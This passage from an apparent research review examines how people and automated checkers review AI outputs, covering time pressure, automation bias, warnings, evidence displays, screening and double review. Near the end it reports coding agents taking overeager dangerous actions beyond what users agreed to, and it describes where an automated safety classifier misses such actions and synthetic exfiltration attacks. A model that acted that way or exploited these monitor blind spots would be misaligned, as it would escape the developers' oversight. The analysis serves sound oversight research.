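where "first" is the expert's own estimate from the earlier round. The weight is 0 if the final estimate equals the expert's first one and 1 if it equals the AI's. It averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, a statistically reliable increase.

This measure counts any change in an expert's estimate as a response to the AI. An expert who first says 30%, then ignores an AI estimate of 50% and happens to say 40%, gets a weight of 0.5. Estimates made in ten seconds probably vary more from one occasion to the next, so some of the increase could be noise.

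The experts followed the AI more closely when its mistake resembled their own earlier one, but this link was somewhat weaker under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts may accept advice more uniformly, whether or not it matches their own judgment.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked at automation bias and at anchoring, the pull of the AI's number on the final estimate. They evidently analysed the same experiment, so their results are not an independent replication. They counted automation bias when an expert working alone had put an image on the correct side of a 25% cut-off, but then followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. This happened in 19 of 280 decisions without time pressure and in 19 of 280 with it.

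The hurried errors were larger, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4. But each group had only 19 cases, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 21 points.

The study measured anchoring with a model that predicts the expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Under time pressure, the coefficient on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the coefficient on the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Noise could again explain some of this. If hurried first estimates are less consistent, they predict the final ones less well, and the model shifts some of their weight to the AI's estimate.

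The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The benefit was larger under pressure, but not reliably so (p = 0.46). Advice had much worse results here than in face matching at the 25% cut-off, which matters for some genetic tests. It moved experts from the wrong side of the cut-off to the right one 29 times, and from the right side to the wrong one 38 times. The AI's cell detections were highly accurate on only about half of the images.

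### Why earlier experiments found a stronger effect

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, and their results improved if the aid was highly reliable and got worse if it wasn't.

Time pressure can even correct excessive distrust of an aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an experiment in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure complied with it and did at least as well as the aid.

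Reviewers who rely on an aid under time pressure can keep doing so after the pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students used an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had worked under time pressure in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it. Continuing to comply serves them well only as long as the aid stays reliable.

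Luggage-screening experiments have found less evidence of such an interaction. The one that allowed five or ten seconds per bag found none. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, allowed 4.5 or 9 seconds. When the aid's advice came first, time pressure harmed performance equally with and without the aid, as the additive prediction implies. When the advice came after people had inspected the bag themselves, time pressure harmed only those who had no aid.

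*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* found that a highly reliable aid removed the harm caused by time pressure in a medical search task. But both the aid and time pressure made people search less, and people using the aid were always less sensitive than the aid alone.

Differences in how strict the deadlines were may explain some of this conflict. Rieger and colleagues point out that the time limits in Rice's experiments were much stricter than theirs and may have forced people to depend on the aid. A screener with five seconds still has some evidence of their own, while someone who has seen almost nothing has little besides the aid to rely on.

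Task difficulty also matters. Tunstall and Rice found that complying under time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. Hua and colleagues first ran their experiment with an easier set of faces and found no significant effect, which they attributed to people doing unexpectedly well without help.

The luggage aid's reliability is a less complete explanation. The aid was right 85% of the time, and Rieger and colleagues argue that it made sense not to depend on it much. That holds for the unhurried screeners, whose sensitivity of 2.81 was higher than the aid's 2.59. The hurried screeners, at only 1.96, had good reason to rely on the aid more but showed no sign of doing so. Like the people matching faces, they may not have noticed how much worse they did when hurried.

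### How firm is the interaction?

The best-supported claim is that a good aid can help people stay accurate under time pressure. Studies have found this effect in tasks with faces, X-ray images, puzzles and simulated drones, but not when luggage screeners saw the advice before they searched. The effect doesn't necessarily mean that hurried people trust the AI more, since they also make more mistakes for it to correct.

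There is moderate evidence that people give the AI's verdict more weight under strict deadlines, and weak evidence that they do so under mild ones. It is even less certain whether haste also makes them let more of the AI's errors through. In the puzzle experiment, haste greatly increased the number of errors let through when advice came first. The face-matching experiment was too small to show whether haste had an effect, and the pathologists followed wrong advice across the cut-off equally often at both paces.

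*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes a task closer to reviewing AI outputs, in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They were less accurate when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25, even when the system revealed more about its reasoning. Lower accuracy could mean they accepted more bad advice, rejected more good advice, or both.

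A coding agent implies equal approval of every command it proposes, so a hurried developer who gives that approval more weight just refuses fewer commands.

A decisive experiment would need far more than two AI errors per condition. It would have to report how often people overrule the AI when it is wrong and when it is right, at several deadlines and with AI aids both better and worse at the task than the people using them. If time pressure only makes people rely more on the AI, both rates should fall together. If it mainly makes them worse at spotting the AI's errors, they should overrule wrong advice less often, without a matching fall in how often they overrule right advice.

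## Which changes to the review catch more problems, and which only trade one error for the other?

An organisation can tell hurried or trusting reviewers to be sceptical, pay them for catching problems, or show them better evidence, and any of these might increase the share of problems they catch. Some of these changes only make reviewers more willing to flag an output, so false alarms rise too. Others help reviewers tell good outputs from bad ones, which can reduce both misses and false alarms.

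Moving the threshold helps if it was in the wrong place. In the running example, a reviewer whose threshold is 1.23, well above the best value of 0.34, catches 41 of 100 problems, for a loss of about 3,080. A warning that lowers the threshold by 0.89 brings it to the best value and cuts the loss to 2,170. If the reviewer's threshold was already at the best value, the same warning lowers it to −0.55. That reviewer then catches 94 problems but raises about 3,230 false alarms, and the loss rises to about 3,530. Raising sensitivity (d′) from 2 to 2.5 helps both reviewers. At the best threshold for the higher sensitivity, a reviewer catches 84 problems with about 630 false alarms, for a loss of about 1,450.

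A change to the review can raise the hit rate by helping reviewers recognize errors, or just by making them flag more, including correct content. The marking scheme in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore treats catching errors and leaving correct content alone as separate objectives, and a candidate has to meet both to rank as skilled.

### Telling reviewers to be sceptical

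Peters and Scharlau (*Interacting with fallible AI*, 2025) tested an instruction to stay sceptical. Across four small experiments, 131 people sorted images, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first and last thirds of the second session, but only 45% of the time in the middle third. Everyone read beforehand that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. One group also read that intuition is a useful guide to those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

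The sceptical group rejected 55.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 54.0% in the other group. It also rejected 14.9% of the right advice, compared with 14.1%. If wrong advice is the problem to catch, these rates give a d′ of about 1.19 for the sceptical group and 1.17 for the other, with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.49. The instruction therefore had almost no effect on d′ or the threshold.

The instruction had a slightly negative effect on how well people sorted the images. Advice raised people's d′ for telling the two kinds of image apart by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. The paper's abstract reports that the instruction worsened performance, but its discussion describes no overall change and a small tendency to worsen, which fits the numbers better. Results were better with the instruction in only one of the four experiments.

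Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants judged whether pictures of fictional tissue samples had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples for them and got 10 wrong, all of which had the same 60–40 mix of cells. Participants then classified more samples without the AI. The table shows the share of the AI's 10 wrong labels that participants followed.

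| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Wrong labels followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 2 (198 people) | Nothing about errors | about 30% |
| 2 | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | about 17% |
| 3 (165 people with AI) | Nothing about errors | 35% |
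| 3 | The same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% |

In the first experiment, the only reliable difference was between people who read "20% wrong" and people who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that wording matters. A general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but the same warning had almost no benefit in the third while the AI was on.

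Vicente and Matute also report that the warning in the third experiment protected people after the AI was switched off, but the evidence for this is weak. Warned people then made errors on 15% of the critical samples, unwarned people on 24%, and people who never had AI help on 6%. Only the unwarned group differed reliably from the group without AI, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ reliably from each other.

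When warnings worked, they added few errors where the AI was right. On the equally difficult samples that the AI labelled correctly, people who had read the 20% figure erred 7% of the time, compared with 5% for people who had read nothing. In the second experiment, both groups erred on about 6% of such samples.

### Why warnings helped in one study and not the other

The most important difference is probably how well people could do the task alone. In the tissue task, people without AI were right about 97% of the time, compared with 83% for the AI. A warned participant who went back to looking at the cells nearly always found the right answer. In the sorting task, people working alone had an average d′ of 0.95, or about 68% correct at a neutral threshold, while the advice was right about 80% of the time overall. They were often wrong when they disagreed with the AI.

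The comparison groups also differed. Peters and Scharlau told all participants that the AI could err, so their experiment measured what an appeal for caution adds to that information. Vicente and Matute's comparison groups were not told that the AI could err, and in the second and third experiments they read only that such systems can help reduce human error. Telling people that the AI errs may account for most of the effect, and the appeal may add little.

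The AI's mistakes were also easier to learn in the tissue task, where they all involved the same kind of sample, than in the sorting task, where they occurred at random. But none of these differences explains why the same warning worked in Vicente and Matute's second experiment and barely worked in their third, so an organisation can't rely on the warning even on an easy task.

Repeating a warning might make it more effective or less. Peters and Scharlau describe a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

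### Rewards, penalties and the effort of refusing

Gaube and colleagues list the perceived negative consequences of errors and of intervening among the influences on an overseer's judgement, which suggests that changing those consequences would move the threshold for intervening. No published experiment seems to have varied rewards, penalties or the effort needed to reject an output for people reviewing AI outputs and reported the rates of both missed problems and false alarms.

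Indirect evidence suggests that payoffs have a weak effect. In the dot task described earlier, people made only about a quarter of the ideal adjustment when one correct answer earned more than another. Hypothetical stakes may have even less effect. Vicente and Matute expected people to resist the AI more when its error would leave a sick patient undiagnosed than when it would send a healthy one for treatment, but neither of the two experiments designed to test this found a reliable difference.

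A bonus for each seeded problem caught would reward a reviewer for flagging everything. To set the reviewer's threshold for flagging correctly, the scheme also has to deduct money for each sound output flagged, with the size of the deduction relative to the bonus matching how serious the organisation considers a false flag relative to a miss. The scheme can't make a reviewer better at telling problems from sound outputs unless the reviewer reads more carefully to earn the money.

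Making refusal as easy as approval should also lower the threshold. Take the earlier reviewer who feels a miss as only five times as bad as a false alarm, and so has a threshold of 1.49, catches 31 of 100 problems and raises about 63 false alarms. Suppose this person is a developer who can approve a command with one key but has to type a reason to refuse it, and that half of what they dislike about a false alarm is the typing. Removing the typing halves the cost of a false alarm and also makes a hit more attractive, since hits required typing too. So

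β* = 99 × 0.5 / 5.5 = 9,

and c falls to 1.10. The developer now catches 46 problems and raises about 180 false alarms. This is a good exchange if a miss does society 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer is no better at recognising a dangerous command.

Many developers avoid the decision altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about coding agents and files. In 80 of them, a user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. An easier refusal button doesn't help these users because they never see the prompt.

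### Removing the recommendation

An interface can shift the threshold without anyone intending it. In the word puzzle that Benk and Miller used, people who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence. The table shows how much the threshold of each of four groups differed from that of a fifth group, which worked alone.

| What the AI gave | Change in c for themes |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
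| A recommendation, an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not reliable) |

People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different, so knowing more didn't prevent the shift. In the first two groups in the table, the threshold also fell from the 10 training puzzles, which came with feedback, to the 10 test puzzles, which didn't.

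People had to detect a theme, not mistakes by the AI, and the paper doesn't separate cases where the AI wrongly said the theme was present from cases where it wrongly said the theme was absent. The shifts therefore don't show whether people objected to the AI less readily.

Benk and Miller argue for designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable, but their case for not showing people a recommendation is weaker than it looks. The gap between the tools-only group and the group with a bare recommendation is 0.10, or about 1.7 standard errors, so the two groups may not differ. People also began with a high threshold for themes, about 1.16 in the paper's model. If about half of the sets contained the theme, a recommendation moved people towards the best threshold.

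The difference in time is clearer. People with tools and no recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a bare recommendation. Over 10,000 outputs, the extra 19.6 seconds each would add about 54 hours of work. But the tools-only group had the largest gain in sensitivity between training and test, so the slower design might be worth the extra time over more than 20 puzzles.

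Hiding a good AI's recommendations from reviewers also takes away the benefit of its correct advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI that helps people check whether court cases meet the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant doesn't respond. Unaided people did worse than the AI on every requirement. People who saw its recommendations followed some wrong ones but caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

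### Source passages, or an explanation

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared one of each. They asked 162 people to check 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Beside each answer, a third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

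The paper reports accuracy and how often people accepted the answers. With 30% of answers wrong, those two figures are enough to estimate both error rates.

| Shown beside the answer | Time per answer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |

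The three groups are almost on the same ROC curve, which means they told correct answers from wrong ones about equally well but differed in how readily they flagged an answer. Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences weren't reliable. But people who saw the explanation missed more than twice as many errors as people who had the full article. Per 100 answers, they had about 10 more misses and 5 fewer false alarms. The explanation is therefore an improvement over the article only if a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss.

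Showing people only the passages didn't raise their sensitivity either, and may have lowered it slightly, but it cut their time by 28%. Compared with the full article, the passages prevented about two misses per 100 answers and added about five false alarms, so they were better if a miss is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with only the passages were somewhat less accurate than people with the whole article, though the difference wasn't reliable. Three paragraphs may leave out what a reader needs to confirm a summary, which would also explain why people with only the passages rejected more correct answers.

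Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer it was given. Despite this instruction, it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. An honest check would probably have misled fewer people. Participants were also members of the public with no stake in the data, and the analysis excluded articles whose supporting material they hadn't opened, so it provides little evidence about reviewers who don't open that material.

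Detailed accounts of how an answer was checked can make an AI reviewer more suspicious, even though they make people less suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* gave five language models restaurant recommendations to check, with increasingly detailed accounts of how another AI had supposedly verified them. The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But as the accounts became longer, the most affected model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described reduced these false alarms. The same labels might help people, who also have to match each piece of evidence to a claim.

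Coding agents often leave out the evidence developers need most. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A command that runs a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. Listing the files that would change should raise sensitivity, much as adding the missing authorisation rules did for automated checkers, but user reports can't show by how much.

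### How the AI reasoned, and at what length

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for a real gain in sensitivity. In a simulation, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. An automated aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, students saw only how the aid weighted speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, they also saw how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

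With the fuller display, students were better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15), and their correct decisions took 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7. They rejected 9% of right advice, down from 14% with the basic display, but the share of wrong advice they rejected barely changed, from 72% to 73%. They caught few extra errors because their threshold for objecting also rose, from 0.25 to 0.39. Had they kept false alarms at 14%, they could have rejected about 81% of the wrong advice. An organisation that mainly wants fewer misses would need to lower reviewers' threshold for objecting when it introduces such a display.

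The display suited this task unusually well. When the aid overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, so a student could spot the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. But a language model's account of its reasoning may be fluent and yet unrelated to how it reached the answer. Tatasciore and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which fuller displays helped people tell right advice from wrong, but also one in which people became worse at rejecting wrong advice.

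A label saying that the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident left students' overall sensitivity unchanged at about 2.0. Students rejected 74% of the aid's wrong advice when it was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident, and they also rejected less of its right advice when it was highly confident. The label changed how readily students rejected advice from case to case, as it should when confidence tracks accuracy, but it didn't help them find the errors.

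Showing reviewers two opposing arguments may be safer than showing one. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether sentences were factually correct. They tended to over-rely on the AI's verdict when they also saw its reasoning or confidence, and showing two outputs with contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce this. Listing two candidate answers without a debate had a more limited effect in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, the list helped people when the AI's answer was right, but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 where it was wrong. The paper calls this over-reliance, but the lack of gain doesn't by itself show that the wrong answers misled people.

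The best length for an output is still unknown. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge an AI's answers to 15 reasoning problems. Seven of the answers had a planted error in the conclusion. The professionals did best on medium-length answers, where they caught an estimated 54% of the errors, compared with 25% in short answers and 31% in long ones. They also wrongly rejected 19% of the correct medium answers, compared with 29% of the short ones and 21% of the long ones. However, the study didn't test the same answer at several lengths, and each length covered only two or three of the planted errors, so the medium answers may have contained the easiest ones. The longest answer had 150 words, far fewer than many outputs that people review at work.

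### Judging first, or asking for help

A reviewer who has already formed a view might be harder to mislead. Kunar (2022) tested this in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Students searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition, and 10% of the images had a cancer pasted in. An aid drew a red box around suspicious areas. It marked 60% of the cancers correctly, put the box in the wrong place for 20% and missed the other 20%. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

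In one experiment, 20 students saw the boxes either at once or after giving a first answer. Judging first reduced missed cancers from 29% to 21% without reliably changing false alarms. It took little extra time, because students gave their first answer in 1.3 seconds and their second about half a second later. The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was right, students who judged first missed more cancers, 11% compared with 6%.

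Some of the improvement may not come from students actually finding the cancer. They never had to point to it, so a student who answered "cancer" because of a misplaced box was still counted as having found it. Kunar thinks something like this happened, because half a second is too short for a fresh search. Overall d′ also didn't change, which puzzles her because fewer misses with the same false alarms should mean better detection.

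Swaroop and colleagues used logic puzzles, which are closer to reviewing an AI's answer. When people had no timer, judging the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer lowered over-reliance by only five points. Judging first can also make people's initial search less thorough. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers at first searched less of an image when they knew an aid would check it afterwards.

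In Kunar's other experiment, students gave a first answer and then chose whether to see the boxes. They asked to see them on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than students who saw the boxes from the start (32% instead of 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% instead of 30%), with no reliable difference in d′. At those rates, letting students choose would lead to about 6 more misses and 117 fewer false alarms per 1,000 images, which is worthwhile if a missed cancer is less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. False alarms fell largely because students rarely saw the misleading boxes. When they did ask for help on a healthy image that the aid had marked, they raised more false alarms than students who saw the boxes from the start.

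Optional help also works only for people who know when they need it, but Kunar's students asked for it about as often on healthy images as on images with cancer. Many also rushed, and 14% of the data was discarded because the answer took less than 0.2 seconds or more than 30 seconds.

### The changes side by side

In the table, "curve" means that reviewers' sensitivity seems to have changed, and "threshold" means that mainly their willingness to object changed. In the last two rows, misses and false alarms refer to cancers, not AI errors.

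| Change | Missed problems | False alarms | Time per output | What moves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be sceptical | Hardly any change | Hardly any change | Not measured | Little, if anything | Moderate: four small experiments with mixed results |
| Warning that the AI errs | Fewer in two experiments, little change in a third | Little or no rise | Not measured | Unclear | Moderate for easy tasks, weak for hard ones |
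| Penalties for misses | Probably fewer | Probably more | Unknown | Threshold | Indirect, from laboratory tasks |
| Refusal as easy as approval | Probably fewer | Probably more | Probably less | Threshold | Theory only |
| Tools instead of a recommendation | Unknown | Unknown | 28.9 → 48.5 seconds | Possibly threshold | Moderate on time, weak on errors |
| Source passages instead of the full text | 26% → 19% | 9% → 16% | 45.8 → 33.0 seconds | Threshold | Moderate: one experiment |
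| AI explanation instead of the full text | 26% → 59% | 9% → 2% | 45.8 → 25.4 seconds | Threshold | Moderate: one experiment with one-sided explanations |
| Showing how the AI reasoned | 28% → 27% | 14% → 9% | 11.7 → 10.7 seconds | Curve and threshold | Fairly strong where the display exposes errors |
| Medium instead of short outputs | 75% → 46% | 29% → 19% | Not measured | Possibly curve | Very weak: 24 people, few errors |
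| Judging before seeing the aid | 29% → 21% | No reliable change | About half a second for the second answer | Unclear | Weak: 20 students |
| Aid only on request | 26% → 32% | 30% → 17% | Unclear | Mostly threshold | Weak: 19 students |

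## How should outputs, time and reviewers be divided?

Better displays and warnings change how a reviewer judges the outputs they read. An organisation also decides which outputs reach a person, how long that person gets for each one, and when a second person checks it. At one minute each, the 10,000 outputs in the running example take about 167 hours to review, and 99% of that time is spent on outputs with nothing wrong.

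### Screening outputs before people see them

Suppose an automated screen checks all 10,000 outputs, flags 95% of the problems and 10% of the sound outputs, and sends only those to a human reviewer. The reviewer receives 95 problems and 990 sound outputs, or 1,085 in all. Problems make up 8.8% of this queue, compared with 1% of all outputs.

Because problems are now much more common, the reviewer should object on weaker evidence. With a miss still 50 times as bad as a false alarm,

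β* = (990/95)/50 = 0.21 and c* = (ln 0.21)/2 = −0.78,

compared with 0.34 before. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the screen's, the reviewer catches 96% of the problems in the queue and wrongly flags 41% of the sound outputs. Counting the five problems that the screen let through, total misses fall from about 26 to 9 and false alarms from 890 to about 410.

| Arrangement | Outputs people read | Problems missed (of 100) | False alarms | Total loss |
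|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads everything | 10,000 | 26 | 890 | 2,170 |
| Screen blocks whatever it flags, no reviewer | 0 | 5 | 990 | 1,240 |
| Screen, then reviewer with the old threshold | 1,085 | 29 | 89 | 1,550 |
| Screen, then reviewer with the new threshold | 1,085 | 9 | 410 | 840 |
| The same, but with related mistakes | 1,085 | 8 | 750 | 1,150 |

A reviewer who keeps the old threshold after a screen is added misses more problems than one who has no screen. People usually adjust too little when the base rate changes, so an organisation that adds a screen should tell reviewers how common problems are in the new queue.

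Much of the improvement comes from the screen, which, with a d′ of 2.9, detects problems better than the reviewer does. The reviewer helps by clearing about 580 of the screen's 990 wrong flags, but also clears three or four real problems.

The reviewer contributes less when the outputs that the screen rates as suspicious also tend to look suspicious to the reviewer. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the screen's ratings and the reviewer's impressions, both among problems and among sound outputs. Sound outputs in the queue then tend to look bad to the reviewer too, so the reviewer can clear only about 240 of them. The loss is only 90 units lower than with no reviewer.

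In practice, reviewers' mistakes overlap. In the August 2026 study, Anthropic also ran its automated checker on the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 paid testers. The checker blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers refused 137, or 15%, of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 6, or about 5%, of the 116 that it allowed. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the checker's misses. Blocking every command that either one stopped would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with the checker alone to 89.6%.

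Overlap may be worse when one language model screens another's outputs. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that the screening model can make errors correlated with those of the system it evaluates, or tend to agree with that system.

The screen also leaves some outputs that nobody reads. In the example, there are 8,915 of these, containing 5 problems. If auditors read 1,000 of them and found no problems, the 95% upper limit would be about 3 problems per 1,000, or 27 among all the unread outputs. The auditors therefore couldn't rule out that the screen misses as many problems as the reviewer did alone. Planting known problems ahead of the screen would take much less work, though it has the usual limits of planted problems.

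### More time for fewer outputs

Screening leaves more time for each output that people read. In Lijo's model, where finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, it is best to check each output for about 50 seconds when 1% of outputs have defects. Checking each of the 10,000 outputs for that long takes about 138 hours and finds 15 of the 100 defects.

If reviewers spend the same 138 hours on the 1,085 outputs that the screen flagged, they have about seven and a half minutes for each. They find 78% of the 95 problems in those outputs, or 74 of the original 100. The calculation assumes that the problems the screen flags are no harder for people to find than the ones it misses. It also ignores false alarms, as Lijo's model does.

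The gain disappears if the organisation cuts total review time in the same proportion as the queue. Reviewers would again have about 50 seconds per output and would find only 14 of the 95.

### Two reviewers for the same output

An organisation can also assign two reviewers to each output. Suppose both have the baseline d′ of 2 and threshold of 0.34, and they judge independently. If one objection is enough to flag an output, the hit rate rises from 74% to 93% and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 17%. If both must object, the rates fall to 55% and 0.8%.

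The first rule has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, and the second as raising it. Neither helps much by itself, because the baseline threshold was already the best one for a single reviewer. The next table also shows what happens when both reviewers adjust their thresholds to suit the rule.

| Rule | Each reviewer's threshold | Problems missed (of 100) | False alarms | Total loss |
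|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.34 | 26 | 890 | 2,170 |
| Flag if either objects | 0.34 | 7 | 1,700 | 2,020 |
| Flag only if both object | 0.34 | 45 | 80 | 2,310 |
| Flag if either objects | 0.77 | 17 | 750 | 1,580 |
| Flag only if both object | −0.31 | 18 | 590 | 1,500 |
| Average their ratings | – | 12 | 480 | 1,090 |

With suitable thresholds, requiring both reviewers to object performs about as well as requiring only one objection, but it takes less work. The second reviewer reads only the outputs the first one flagged, about 2,500, instead of the ones the first one passed, which are most of the queue.

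Averaging works best because it keeps information that a yes or no throws away. Both people rate how suspicious each output looks, and the organisation flags it if the average is high enough. Averaging leaves the distance between the two bell curves unchanged but narrows them, so

joint d′ = individual d′ × √[2/(1 + r)],

where r is the correlation between the two people's impressions of outputs of the same kind. With unrelated impressions the joint d′ is 2.8. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 2.3, and the loss is about 1,700 instead of 1,090.

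The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two forms of double review in its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A second reviewer can check the first one's decision, or both can judge the case without knowing the other's decision. According to the guidance, judging separately prevents the first opinion from biasing the second. This keeps r low in the formula, but it can't remove the correlation that arises because some problems are hard for everyone or both reviewers had the same training.

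Breast screening gives some idea of what a second reader adds, though the readers there are looking for cancers rather than AI mistakes. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed 257,671 mammograms taken in southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018. The first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers and correctly cleared 97.8% of healthy cases. Two readers, with arbitration when they disagreed, detected 73.9% and cleared 97.9%, which raised d′ from about 2.4 to 2.7.

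If the second reader had been as good as the first and their misses had been unrelated, together they would have spotted 87% of the cancers. The actual figure is lower partly because arbitration can dismiss a correct suspicion, and probably also because the two readers missed some of the same cancers. The published rates don't show how much each cause contributed.

### An automated checker in the developer's place

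Anthropic's two-stage checker, a classifier based on a language model, skips file reads and code edits inside the project, since a developer can later review and undo the edits. It checks other actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

The first stage is told to err towards blocking, so the second stage's job is to clear actions that were wrongly blocked. In the March 2026 results given earlier, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real overeager actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

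The second stage is worthwhile if dangerous actions are rare. If one in every 1,000 actions is dangerous, it prevents roughly 780 false alarms for each extra miss it causes. If one in 100 is dangerous, it prevents about 77, which is still worthwhile if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the running example.

The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the 95% interval around the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Those actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. An action that nobody noticed could not enter the test, so the true miss rate might be higher.

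In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to have its history overwritten. Making the classifier more suspicious of dangerous-looking commands wouldn't correct this mistake, because the classifier misjudged what the user's request covered.

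The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to repeat the agent's mistake. When an action is wrongly blocked, the agent usually only has to retry, because it receives the reason and looks for another way. A person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so these interruptions should be rare unless something unusual is happening.

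The classifier's 89% catch rate in August is close to the 83% implied by the March test, but the August commands were clearly dangerous replacements for ordinary prompts, while the March actions were real attempts to help that went too far. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for August.

In a test with the AI safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic did this mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment it protects, which should improve sensitivity. But this test also lacks false-alarm rates from before and after the change, so a lower threshold could explain some of the improvement.

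Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, though, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It said in March that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier was "arguably a regression". The testers met the dangerous command among many routine prompts, so their low catch rate doesn't contradict this advice. Someone who sees only a few consequential commands a day may read them properly. That is the main argument for automating review of the rest, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of it.

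### Automated reviewers have thresholds too

An organisation that automates its first check also has to monitor that check's threshold. In *Beyond Accuracy*, when the customer reviews had no restaurant labels, adding the longest account of another AI's supposed checks raised false alarms across the five language models from 39% to 60%. The threshold fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while sensitivity (d′) stayed roughly level, going from 2.4 to 2.7.

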